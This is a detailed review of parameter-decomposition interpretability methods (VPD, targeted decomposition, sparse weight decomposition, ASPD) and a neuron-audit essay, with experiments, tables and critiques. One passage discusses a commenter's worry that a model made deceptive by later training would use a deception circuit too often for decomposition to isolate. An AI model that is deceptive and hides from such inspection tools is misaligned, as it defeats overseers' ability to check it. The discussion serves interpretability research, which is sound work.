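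VPD also has far more information when it chooses its active parts. A transcoder's encoder reads one layer's input at one position in the text. VPD's importance function reads the inputs to all 24 matrices at every position, including later ones, so its choice of parts in the first layer can depend on what the original model computes in the last. This may let it choose fewer parts. None of the three counts includes the work of choosing the parts, and the team did not test transcoders whose encoders had access to as much information.

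### Can people tell what the parts respond to?

A sparse description is not much use if nobody can understand its parts, so the team used intruder detection to test whether the parts were understandable. A language model is given several passages that activate the same part and one that doesn't, and must pick out the odd one. The intruder is easier to find when the other passages have more in common. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

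The first difficulty was deciding when a subcomponent counts as active. One measure is its activation, which is how much of its input direction is present in the current activations, multiplied by the length of its output direction. The other is its causal importance. A subcomponent can have a high activation without being important, because later computation may suppress its effect. One query subcomponent in the second layer has a high activation on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb.

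Bushnaq and colleagues used causal importance for the test, and VPD's scores improved much more than slightly when they ignored importances below 0.1. With that cutoff, subcomponents scored about as well as entries from transcoders with standard training, and better than those from transcoders trained on the final output. The team justifies the cutoff by pointing out that it raises the model's loss by only 0.01.

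This defence is reasonable but incomplete. The low importances contribute little to the average prediction, so a researcher who ignores them loses little. But they still count towards the 205 subcomponents that the model uses at a typical position, so that figure includes uses that make the parts harder to interpret. The team also don't describe a similar cutoff for weakly active transcoder entries, and one might have improved the transcoders' scores too. Heap and colleagues found that a different automated test gave similar scores to dictionaries from trained and random networks, so a good coherence score doesn't establish that a part belongs to the network's computation.

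Transcoders with standard training matched VPD on coherence but had a higher loss at equal sparsity. Transcoders trained on the final output could reach a lower loss than VPD, but their entries were less coherent and they failed when the test changed. VPD was competitive on both loss and coherence, which is a better argument for it than either result alone.

### What happens with four times the capacity

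The paper on stochastic parameter decomposition argued that a transcoder would keep splitting features as its dictionary grew, but that subcomponents that must sum to the weights would not. To test this on the language model, the team ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original 38,912 subcomponents. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it activated at least once in a million tokens.

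The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, although the largest had eight times the capacity of the smallest. Sparsity and reconstruction barely changed either. By contrast, transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 entries used nearly all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every other model they have decomposed, including a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

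The main run is one of the four, yet its usual count is 9,972 alive subcomponents. That count treats a subcomponent as alive if its average importance is above one in a million, but the two definitions as worded can't explain the difference. Importance is never more than 1, so a subcomponent whose average exceeds one in a million must have nonzero importance on more than one token in a million. Every subcomponent alive by the average should therefore also be alive by the activation count, so the activation count should be the higher of the two.

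"Activated" probably meant exceeding some cutoff that the paper doesn't state. For example, a subcomponent with an importance of 0.01 on one token in a thousand has an average importance of ten in a million. That is enough to count as alive, but with a cutoff of 0.1 the subcomponent would never count as activated. The team warn elsewhere that subcomponents often have tiny, meaningless activations, and they prefer the average because this makes a cutoff hard to choose. The flat curve depends less on the exact cutoff than the figure of 6,500 does, as long as the team used the same cutoff for every run.

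The training penalties alone probably don't explain why the curve flattened. They do discourage one kind of surplus part: if two subcomponents are halves of one matrix and the network needs both at the same positions, the importance penalty counts both, so merging them reduces the penalty. But the penalties also encourage the kind of splitting found in sparse dictionaries, in which narrow parts serve different inputs, because it reduces the frequency penalty and leaves the importance penalty unchanged. If nothing else prevented this, training should use extra capacity to make ever narrower parts.

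The masks should prevent this, because they also switch on narrow parts meant for other inputs, which ruins the output. This argument is convincing, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the masks, because the team did not repeat the four runs without them. Spare subcomponents might also stay unused because they drop out early in training.

In Lakatos's terms, this is one of the programme's better results. Its developers predicted the contrast before anyone had tested it on a language model. They based the prediction on the requirement that parts add up to the weights, which belongs to the programme's hard core. The growth of transcoder dictionaries was already familiar from earlier work on feature splitting, so the new fact is the flat curve for VPD. However, the parts themselves can change even if their number stays constant.

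### Splitting and agreement between seeds

The team checked directly for splitting by comparing the output directions of parts in small and large decompositions. Two parts counted as a match if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.5. Of the entries in the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% had more than one match in the larger one, compared with only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run when matched against the largest.

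The gap is wide, but a subcomponent can have a low number of matches for two reasons. It may not have split, or the other run may contain nothing like it. An experiment with different random seeds suggests that the second reason matters. For each part in one run, the team found the most similar part in another run of the same size, then averaged these similarities:

| Method | What they compared | Average best similarity |
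|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, standard training | Dictionary entries | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, standard training | Dictionary entries | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final output | Dictionary entries | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final output | Dictionary entries | 0.35 |
| VPD | Output directions | 0.48 |
| VPD | Input directions | 0.52 |
| VPD | Whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
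| VPD | Groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |

An average best similarity of 0.48 is below the 0.5 needed for even one match, so many subcomponents probably had none. The team report similar results for cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7. This partly answers the objection, since at 0.3 a typical subcomponent should have at least one match. A count of the subcomponents with no match, one match and several matches would have been more informative.

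The cosine similarity for whole subcomponents understates how well their individual directions agree. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their input and output directions, so if both of those are 0.5, the matrices' similarity is only 0.25. The fairer figure to compare with transcoders is therefore about 0.5. That is far above the 0.13 for untrained subcomponents and slightly above the figure for transcoders trained on the final output, but well below the 0.81 for per-layer transcoders with standard training.

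Paulo and Belrose used disagreement between seeds as evidence against sparse autoencoders, and by that standard VPD does worse than an ordinary transcoder. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that they are unsure how much weight to give this disagreement, because neural networks may be able to represent the same computation in many ways, so there might be many equally good decompositions. They say the same may be true of dictionaries, and they value mechanistic faithfulness more than agreement between seeds.

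Their reply may be correct, but it is a large concession. If the weights have many equally good decompositions, a researcher can't treat a subcomponent from one run as the only correct description of a mechanism, and she needs to know which of her conclusions would hold with a new seed. Gerasimov and colleagues defended sparse autoencoders by showing that the unstable dictionary entries cover the same region of activation space in every run. Something similar could be true of VPD if different runs divide the same mechanisms differently. In that case, comparing groups of subcomponents should have helped, but it raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. The team had not tuned the grouping carefully, so this result doesn't rule the idea out.

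### Previous-token attention across several heads

Transcoders replace MLP layers, and researchers have struggled to find equivalents for attention. VPD decomposes the matrices of an attention layer the same way it decomposes those of an MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest this may be the first satisfying decomposition of attention computations that involve several heads at once.

In each head, the query matrix acts on the current position and the key matrix on earlier ones, and together they give each earlier position a score. The higher the score, the more attention the head pays to that position. Once VPD has split both matrices into rank-one subcomponents, the score is a sum of contributions from pairs, each with one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent:

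```
contribution = (query input · V_q) × (U_q · R U_k) × (key input · V_k)
```

The first factor measures how much of the query subcomponent's input direction is present at the current position, and the last measures the same for the key subcomponent's input direction at the earlier position. The middle factor measures how well their output directions match within a head. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions, which is how this model represents word order. If the first and last factors are 2 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the score when the match is 0.5 at a distance of one token, and subtracts 0.6 when the match is −0.1 at a distance of 20 tokens.

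The team focused on the model's second layer, whose query and key matrices have only 15 and 48 alive subcomponents, giving 720 pairs. One of the layer's six heads places about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Researchers usually call this a previous-token head, but several other heads in the layer also attend considerably to that token.

A single pair, the query subcomponent q:316 and the key subcomponent k:329, seems to be responsible in all of them. q:316 is important on 96.7% of tokens and k:329 on 99.8%, and each is the largest in its matrix. In several heads, their contribution is strongly positive at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Having weights in several heads is poor evidence on its own, because a rank-one piece of the whole matrix covers all the heads unless training shrinks it in some of them.

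The ablation test is better evidence. Ablating q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference to average attention. But q:316 also works with other key subcomponents, so ablating it disrupts more than its interaction with k:329. For example, q:316 and k:119, which is important on punctuation, brackets and line breaks, together direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. To isolate the pair q:316 and k:329, the team also removed only that pair's contribution to the attention scores on individual prompts, and attention to recent tokens again fell sharply.

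These results show that a behaviour usually credited to one head belongs to a part that spans several, but they don't explain why the model needs several heads for it. The team compared what the heads read and write when they attend to the previous token, and found weak evidence that each head carries mostly different information. That would make sense, since one head can read only 128 of the 768 available dimensions.

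Other pairs are more selective. The earlier verb subcomponent, q:308, responds to k:218, which is active on "it", and to k:485, which is active mainly on "there" but also on "here" and "it". These two pairs act almost entirely in two of the six heads and help the model recognise phrases such as "it is" and "there are". The detection is crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Finding this mistake is mildly encouraging, because someone only reading sensible grammar into the parts would be less likely to notice it.

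### Circuits that are always active

An author also gave the pair q:316 and k:329 as a counterexample when replying to the commenter who worried that the circuits most important for safety might be active too often for VPD to find. The commenter had guessed that a circuit for playing a deceptive character might be active on one token in 10,000 during a model's initial training, but far more often if later training made the model itself deceptive.

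That example proves less than it seems to. It shows that VPD can find a part that is always active, but the harder task is to separate two such parts in the same matrix. Suppose that two circuits are each needed on a fraction q of tokens, independently of each other. A correct decomposition has an average of 2q parts in use per token. A decomposition that mixes the circuits needs both of its parts whenever the network needs either circuit, an average of 4q − 2q²:

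| How often the network needs each circuit | Parts in use, correct decomposition | Parts in use, mixed decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.00 |

The importance penalty still clearly favours the correct decomposition at a frequency of 50%, but only barely at 99%. If the network always needs the two circuits together, the penalty favours neither decomposition at any frequency. This agrees with the author's concession about circuits that are always in use. He did not know whether the present method would work in practice for circuits that are very common but not always in use.

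The commenter also doubted that transformers are very sparse inside, but thought small ones might still have sparse explanations, because the world they model can probably be explained in sparse terms. VPD's average of 205 active subcomponents per position is evidence of sparsity in one small model, but it is weak evidence about a larger model after the kind of later training the commenter had in mind.

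### A pronoun and a closing bracket

The team drew attribution graphs to trace computations through the whole model. The nodes are subcomponents at particular positions, and each edge estimates how much one node directly affects another. The estimate is a gradient multiplied by the earlier subcomponent's activation and causal importance. The model uses hundreds of subcomponents even on a short prompt, so the team first retrained the importances for one prediction on one prompt and discarded every subcomponent unnecessary for that prediction. They did this with and without an adversary.

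In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Two paths contribute most to this prediction. One starts at "princess" and carries gender information to the next position through attention in the last layer. Ablating one subcomponent of that layer's output matrix changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other path starts at "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns in general.

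Without the adversary, six subcomponents on these two paths seemed to be enough:

| Graph for "her" | Subcomponents | Probability of "her", unimportant parts removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained with an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Retrained without one | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents predicted "her" after "The lady lost", but the prediction vanished under adversarial masks, so the other parts can't all be irrelevant. Bushnaq and colleagues think the small graph captures how the model promotes "her" but leaves out whatever suppresses other continuations. Results like this make them doubt other methods of finding subnetworks.

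The larger graph is also incomplete. The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The graph gives it a lower probability under adversarial masks, but a probability close to 1 when the unimportant parts are removed. The retraining rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the original probability, so it did not favour keeping the parts of the model that lower that probability.

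For "The prince lost his crown", the larger graph had 160 subcomponents, and 95 of the 150 from the first graph appeared in it at the same positions. The path for pronouns in general was present without the path for femaleness. When the team ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents of the prince's small graph, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts "his" by default unless information about a female subject overrides it.

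The second circuit closes a bracket. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547, which requires information about the opening bracket. The graph has 158 subcomponents, and attention carries this information in two main steps. In the second layer, q:316 works with k:329 and k:119 to bring it to the position of "v". In the third, it helps trigger a more specific query for an opening bracket or similar symbol.

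Ablating the second layer's attention output subcomponents at that position cuts the probability of ">" to 0.015. Ablating the third layer's cuts it to 0.02, but raises the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicts that a bracket will close, but no longer identifies which type. Two subcomponents in later MLP layers also help predict ">", and ablating both reduces its probability to 0.046.

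This case shows most clearly why adversarial masks matter. When the team ablated the second layer's attention outputs from the graph and removed all the unimportant parts, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the effect of the same ablation on the original model. Testing the graph without adversarial masks would have wrongly suggested that the second layer's attention was unnecessary.

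### Why an attribution graph is not yet an explanation

An attribution graph shows which parts influenced which, but nobody could compute the model's output from it. Take two neurons that each read inputs a and b:

```
first neuron:    a + b
second neuron:   ReLU(a + b − 1)
```

When a and b are both 1, the gradient is 1 for each input in both neurons, so the attributions are identical. But the first neuron outputs 2 and the second outputs 1, and if b falls to 0, they output 1 and 0. The attributions therefore don't show that the first neuron adds its inputs while the second detects a combination of them.

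Bushnaq and colleagues accept that they have therefore not explained the model's computation. To do so, they would have to describe how subcomponents interact at each nonlinear function, and these interactions could be very complicated. They made a preliminary measurement of how often two subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. The results were fairly encouraging, because many of the strong interactions were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the others. The measure is crude and does not capture whether an interaction affects the output.

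Attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoders have the same limitation. VPD's advantage is that its nodes are pieces of the model's own weights and its graphs include attention. But the team did not draw a transcoder graph for either prompt, so there is no direct evidence that VPD explains a circuit better than transcoders do.

### Editing emoticons

If subcomponents are real pieces of the model's computation, changing one should change the model in a predictable way. The team tried to make the model complete every emoticon, such as ":)" or ";)", as a surprised face, ":o". Changing how the model treats colons in general would not work, because most colons don't begin emoticons.

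The team found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that were active on the first character of an emoticon and had little or no activation elsewhere, even on the same characters. They edited one by hand, keeping its input direction and replacing its output direction with the one that raises the probability of "o", multiplied by an adjustable strength. The edit required no training on examples.

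For comparison, they changed the same matrix with LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that trains a small, low-rank update to the weights. They trained it on either 10 or 947 passages, each with an emoticon and up to 20 tokens on either side. The training rewarded the prediction of "o" and penalised changes to the other predictions in the passage. The team then measured side effects by how far the edited model's predictions diverged from the original's:

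| Comparison | Side effects on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon | Side effects on text in general |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on 10 passages | Smaller than the manual edit's | Larger than the manual edit's |
| LoRA trained on 947 passages | Smaller | Smaller |

The manual edit beat LoRA only when LoRA had very few examples, and only on text unlike the passages LoRA was trained on. The team say they used the first editing technique they tried. The edited layer is not the last one, so its new output also passes through another layer, which may cause some of the side effects. They also describe the example as "cherry picked", since they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them.

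The design of the test makes the result harder to interpret. The chosen subcomponent's causal importance determined which tokens counted as emoticons, both for training LoRA and for measuring success. If the subcomponent misses some emoticons, the test misses them too. LoRA's training passages were also selected using the decomposition, so the experiment doesn't measure how well LoRA would do with independently collected examples. The manual edit needed no examples only because the team had already trained the decomposition, which took far more data and computation than training LoRA did.

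The edit's success is still some evidence that the subcomponent's input direction detects emoticons in context, since writing "o" in response to a poor detector would have disrupted ordinary text. It is weak evidence for parameter decomposition over sparse dictionaries, because a researcher could make a similar change with a transcoder, by finding an entry that is active on emoticons and adding the direction for "o" to the model's activations whenever that entry is active. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to replace transcoders, but they compared their edit with fine-tuning and not with a transcoder edit.

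## Targeted, hybrid and neuron-based alternatives, July to November 2026

Decomposing the four-layer model with VPD took more computation than training it, which is a lot for a researcher who only wants to know how a model handles one kind of text. In July, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) proposed targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), which aims to find only the parts that a model uses on chosen inputs.

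### Separating the chosen inputs from everything else

Running the ordinary method on the chosen inputs alone, as in the earlier decomposition of GPT-2 Small on two sentences, leaves too much undetermined. Take the small layer from the first section, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and suppose that the only chosen input is (1, 1). The layer outputs (3, 3), and so does each of these rank-one pieces:

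```
A = | 1.5  1.5 |        A′ = | 3  0 |
    | 1.5  1.5 |             | 3  0 |
```

A and A′ give the same output on (1, 1). But on (1, −1), A outputs (0, 0) and A′ outputs (3, 3), so removing A′ from the layer would damage the output on that input, which is outside the chosen set.

Targeted parameter decomposition therefore trains on a second stream of ordinary text. The remainder, W minus the sum of the subcomponents, stays fully on for ordinary text. An adversary can remove any amount of it on the chosen inputs, so the subcomponents must reproduce the output there by themselves. The importance penalty applies to both streams but not to the remainder. In the example, the layer gives the right output on (1, −1) without A but not without A′, so only A′ has to count as important there, and the penalty favours A.

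VPD also has a remainder, but penalises its size so heavily that almost nothing is left in it, whereas in tPD the remainder can hold most of the network.

When tPD targeted three of the 100 inputs to the toy network from the compressed-computation experiments, it found three subcomponents in the input matrix. It could do this with as few as five slots per matrix, whereas the full method needs at least 100, and it converged in about 500 steps instead of 2,500.

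### A model that only handles CSS

Vigouroux and Sharkey then used CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, as the target for the four-layer language model. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents instead of 9,972. The divergence under the training adversary was 0.45, with about 90 subcomponents in use at each position. They describe the result as at least as accurate as the full decomposition, but CSS is probably easier to reconstruct than the mixture of text the full decomposition covered.

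When the 1,638 subcomponents were run without the rest of the model, their predictions on CSS were fairly close to the original model's, with a divergence of about 0.6. The divergence was 2 or more on every other language tested. The reduced model tended to predict a single word, such as "the" for English and "count" for Python.

The reverse operation, removing the model's ability to write CSS, is harder because many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also active on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for those often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, and another helped predict units such as "px" after a number. Removing such subcomponents one at a time made the model's predictions worse on CSS but did not change them on other languages.

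### Swapping two completions

They also applied the method to a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings, three times as many as VPD had decomposed. They targeted two prompts from Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The decomposition had 248 subcomponents, some of which were active on only one of the prompts. By removing those, they could erase either completion with almost no effect on other text. When they trained a decomposition on the two prompts alone, removing any of its subcomponents heavily affected other text.

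Training on ordinary text already rewards subcomponents that are harmless to remove there, so the clean erasure is a weaker test than a second experiment. Vigouroux and Sharkey took a subcomponent specific to each prompt and swapped their output directions, keeping their input directions the same. They also rescaled the output directions to account for differences in activation. For example, if the "np" subcomponent has an activation of 2 on its prompt and the "pd" subcomponent has an activation of 4 on its own, the "np" subcomponent needs the "pd" output direction doubled to write the same amount.

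Vigouroux and Sharkey made this swap for two pairs of subcomponents, one in an attention layer and one in an MLP. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", even inside realistic code, while its predictions on most other text barely changed. They tried no other pairs, so they didn't select this result from many failures. Training did not reward this behaviour, which makes it the kind of new fact that Lakatos wanted a programme to predict. But Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised phrases are an easy case, and they didn't try the same swap with a transcoder.

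### What a partial decomposition gives up

The hard core of parameter decomposition includes the requirement that the parts add up to the original weights. In tPD, any set of subcomponents meets this requirement, because the remainder is defined as whatever they leave out. Sharkey argued in 2025 that no mechanism can be missing if the parts add up to the weights, but in tPD the sum is correct even if the subcomponents miss most mechanisms. The case for the subcomponents therefore depends entirely on the ablation tests and the importance penalty.

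tPD may miss some mechanisms even on the chosen inputs. If either of two mechanisms in a model is enough for a task, the penalty favours keeping one and leaving the other in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with two attention layers that could each do the whole task, and tPD missed much of this duplication. They also found preliminary signs of missing duplicates in the CSS decomposition, though not in the one for numpy and pandas. Missing duplicates would be a serious problem for someone who wants to erase every copy of a fact. Full decomposition has a similar weakness, but its remainder is too small to contain much.

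The subcomponents also depend on the choice of target. In the four-layer model, the two Python prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents of the full decomposition, but tPD needed only 77 for the same prompts. If two mechanisms in one matrix are always active together at constant strengths, a single rank-one piece can replace both. In the toy network with an identity matrix, which needs two subcomponents, tPD recovered only the slice that the target feature passes through when the target was a single feature, but it recovered the whole matrix when the target was three features.

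Chughtai and Bushnaq had complained that the features autoencoders find depend heavily on the training data, although the network under study is fixed. The same complaint now applies to tPD, but it is less damaging than it sounds because the results for different targets were fairly consistent. Of the 77 subcomponents, 69 strongly matched ones from separate decompositions of the two prompts. Two runs with different seeds also agreed well, especially on input directions.

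But nobody could assemble an account of the whole model from such runs. At 7% of the compute each, covering 15 subjects the size of CSS would take more compute than a full decomposition, and the results would contain merged and overlapping pieces. The original aim was to find a network's own parts, regardless of what anyone wants to know about it. Targeted decomposition only identifies which weights matter for some inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey suggest it could still serve the original aim indirectly, by providing experiments that need little compute and known results for tuning a full decomposition.

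### Sparse connections instead of sparse use

Researchers can also make weights easier to understand by training a transformer from the start with most of its weights at zero, though this takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model of similar ability. Even then, most of the remaining weights are hard to explain. In July, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reported finding short descriptions for 12 to 31% of the weights in a transformer trained to be sparse.

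Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, published in August, tried to get sparse weights from an ordinary model after training. They approximate each matrix W by a product AB, in which both A and B consist mostly of zeros:

```
minimise   average of ‖hW − hAB‖²  over recorded inputs h
subject to (nonzero entries in A) + (nonzero entries in B) ≤ K
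```

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one unit, which reads a few entries of the input and writes to a few entries of the output. In GPT-2 Small, for example, an MLP's output matrix has about 2.4 million entries. At 50% sparsity, A and B together have about 1.2 million nonzero entries.

The units in sparse weight decomposition resemble VPD's subcomponents but are sparse in a different way. VPD's subcomponents can connect every input to every output, though the model uses few of them at a time. Sparse weight decomposition has few connections, but its units are active on all inputs, and it has no importance function. It therefore doesn't rely on the assumption, shared by sparse dictionaries and parameter decomposition, that a network uses few of its parts on any one input.

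For one matrix in GPT-2 Small, the method reached a low error after a few thousand tokens, whereas transcoders needed about a million. Yan and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of units that could account for the model's behaviour on four tasks, such as picking the right pronoun. They compared methods only when the replaced matrices gave almost exactly the same loss. The original version of VPD never got close enough, so they changed it to test the matrix's output instead of the model's. Sparse weight decomposition needed fewer connections than either this version or a transcoder, and the same was true for one matrix in the much larger Qwen3.5-27B.

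Counting connections favours a method that limits them. Yan and colleagues used singular value decomposition as a control, and its units have nearly every possible connection by construction. The control shows that the advantage comes from the zeros in A and B rather than from splitting the matrix. It doesn't show that the network computes in these units, since a network could use many connections to perform one simple operation.

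When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. They then trained the nonzero entries further on text, which reduced the loss to 3.44, slightly below the 3.45 of an equally sparse model trained from scratch on more than 100 times as much text. However, this extra training optimized the model's predictions rather than its agreement with the original weights, so the result is a new sparse model that started from GPT-2, and explaining it might reveal little about GPT-2. Yan and colleagues also found that units feeding the same nonlinear function interact, and they warn against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning.

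### Weight components tied to features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai's method, published in September, combines the two approaches more directly. Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition, or ASPD, gives every rank-one piece of a matrix its own feature in the activations, and uses the piece only when its feature is active. Cao and colleagues first define the ideal version in terms of cause and effect. If a piece writes a feature, removing the piece should change that feature and few others. If it reads one, removing the feature should change whether the model uses the piece. Testing every pairing of 24,576 pieces with as many features would take about 600 million interventions at each training step, so ASPD builds the pairing into its design:

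```
features:         z = sparse encoding of the activations r in the model's main stream
activations:      r̂ = D z
matrix output:    ŷ = Σ u_c (v_c · x)       over the pieces c with z_c above 0
loss:             ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ ‖r − r̂‖²
```

The first term makes the active pieces reproduce the output of the chosen matrix, so training gets a signal directly at that matrix. VPD instead learns from changes in the model's final output, which may be many layers away. The second term makes z a sparse autoencoder's description of the stream.

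Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models. They scored the pieces with an intruder test like the one Bushnaq and colleagues had used, on which random guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder for a single matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a loss on the sum of the weights | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
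| The same, with a loss on random ablations | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, ignoring importances up to 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

VPD scores at or barely above chance on the two larger models. This weakens the claim that parameter decomposition is nearly ready for the models people care about. But VPD is sensitive to its settings, and Cao and colleagues used the same VPD loss weights on all three models. They tried adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically, which didn't help. A score at chance suggests that training failed, so it is weak evidence about the parts a successful run would find.

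ASPD also did better than VPD at editing. When Cao and colleagues removed the ASPD pieces with the strongest effect on one feature of Qwen3 8B, the change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. But only about 5% of ASPD's total effect on the features fell on the intended one. The features came from a separate sparse autoencoder, so the test assumes that dictionary entries are the right units for judging an edit. A method that found the network's mechanisms but divided them differently from the autoencoder would score badly.

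### The cost of dropping the sum

ASPD has no loss on the sum of the weights and no loss on ablation. The small layer shows what can go wrong without them. Suppose it receives only multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), and ASPD learns these two pieces:

```
| 3  0 |   active on (1, 1)          |  1  0 |   active on (1, −1)
| 3  0 |                             | -1  0 |
```

The first piece outputs (3, 3) on (1, 1) and the second outputs (1, −1) on (1, −1). Both outputs are exactly right, with one piece active per input. But neither piece uses the second input coordinate, and their sum has rows (4, 0) and (2, 0), whereas the layer's are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The missing information comes from the gates, which select the right piece for each input. VPD would rule out this split, because on (1, 1) turning on the second piece as well changes the output to (4, 2). Nothing in ASPD favours A and B over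 this split.

Cao and colleagues accept that the ablation loss has valuable properties and leave adapting it to ASPD for later work. In their experiment, adding the loss to the transcoder cut the score on Qwen3 8B from 0.60 to 0.22. A network's real mechanisms may be harder to describe than the entries of a dictionary, so that methods which stay closer to the weights get lower scores. Or they may have combined the losses badly, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

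They also show that a transcoder can be written as a special case of their method, in which each piece reads the same direction that decides whether it is active, and conclude that a transcoder is a form of parameter decomposition. This is true only under their definition, which doesn't require the pieces to add up to anything. Accepting this definition would mean that Bushnaq and colleagues had to give up the assumption that distinguishes their programme, while people who train transcoders wouldn't have to change what they do.

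### The circuit for choosing a name

The circuit that Cao and colleagues traced in GPT-2 Small is the best case for combining the approaches. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, and earlier researchers had identified the attention heads that perform it. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others (the S-inhibition heads) use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name.

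Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of the model at once, with 6,144 pieces in each, and scored the connection between an earlier piece and a later one:

```
score = average of (how much the earlier piece writes while the later one is active)
        × (u of the earlier piece · v of the later one)
```

The score is high if the two pieces are active on the same text and the second reads the direction that the first writes. In a head known to detect repeated patterns, one query piece was active on names and one key piece on the words after names. Removing the pair suppressed the head's usual attention. An output piece of that head and one from a head that detects duplicates were among the strongest contributors to a later S-inhibition head. Removing one query piece and one key piece from the S-inhibition head's weights substantially weakened its attention at the position where it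 occurs in the known circuit.

This goes further than a list of features, because it shows which directions in the weights connect one step to the next. Cao and colleagues used no labels from the known circuit in training, but they knew what to look for when they interpreted the pieces. Some of the pieces they found were too coarse, such as one for "a word after a name" where the circuit seems to need "the word after John", and they only partly understood several others.

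The circuit is good evidence that features and weights are complementary descriptions. A feature gives a readable name to what a piece of a matrix reads or writes, and the piece connects that feature to another. But the two programmes differ in how they choose the parts. ASPD chooses them with a sparse dictionary, so its pieces can reproduce the dictionary's faults. If an autoencoder has one entry for red squares but the network reads colour and shape separately, ASPD will still look for a piece of the weights that handles red squares.

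### Neurons with one main job

All these methods replace a network's neurons with something else, which may not be necessary. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the entries of sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace circuits. On 15 October, Nick Cammarata went much further in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He works at Goodfire, as do the main developers of parameter decomposition.

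Cammarata now rejects a view he helped to create. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he co-wrote a well-known 2020 paper on the neurons of vision models and later started OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically. That project could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that he has used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 of them, and now thinks that about 70% of the sample have one main meaning.

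His figures for newer models are higher. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In the passages that thezvi quotes, he says about 90% of poles have a single main job, though these often respond to a few related things as well. About 7% do two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the last 2 to 4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters and has promised details in a technical companion paper.

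The essay's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron. Cammarata now says it detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes inhibit it.

Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures of meanings in a neuron arise through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which the neuron's main meaning gives rise to related ones during training. For example, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In superposition, by contrast, the meanings that share a neuron are unrelated. He argues that if networks use only generalisation, or nearly so, researchers can study their neurons directly, and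 each neuron they understand will make the next one easier to understand. He adds that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that claim "highly speculative".

### Objections to the audit

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

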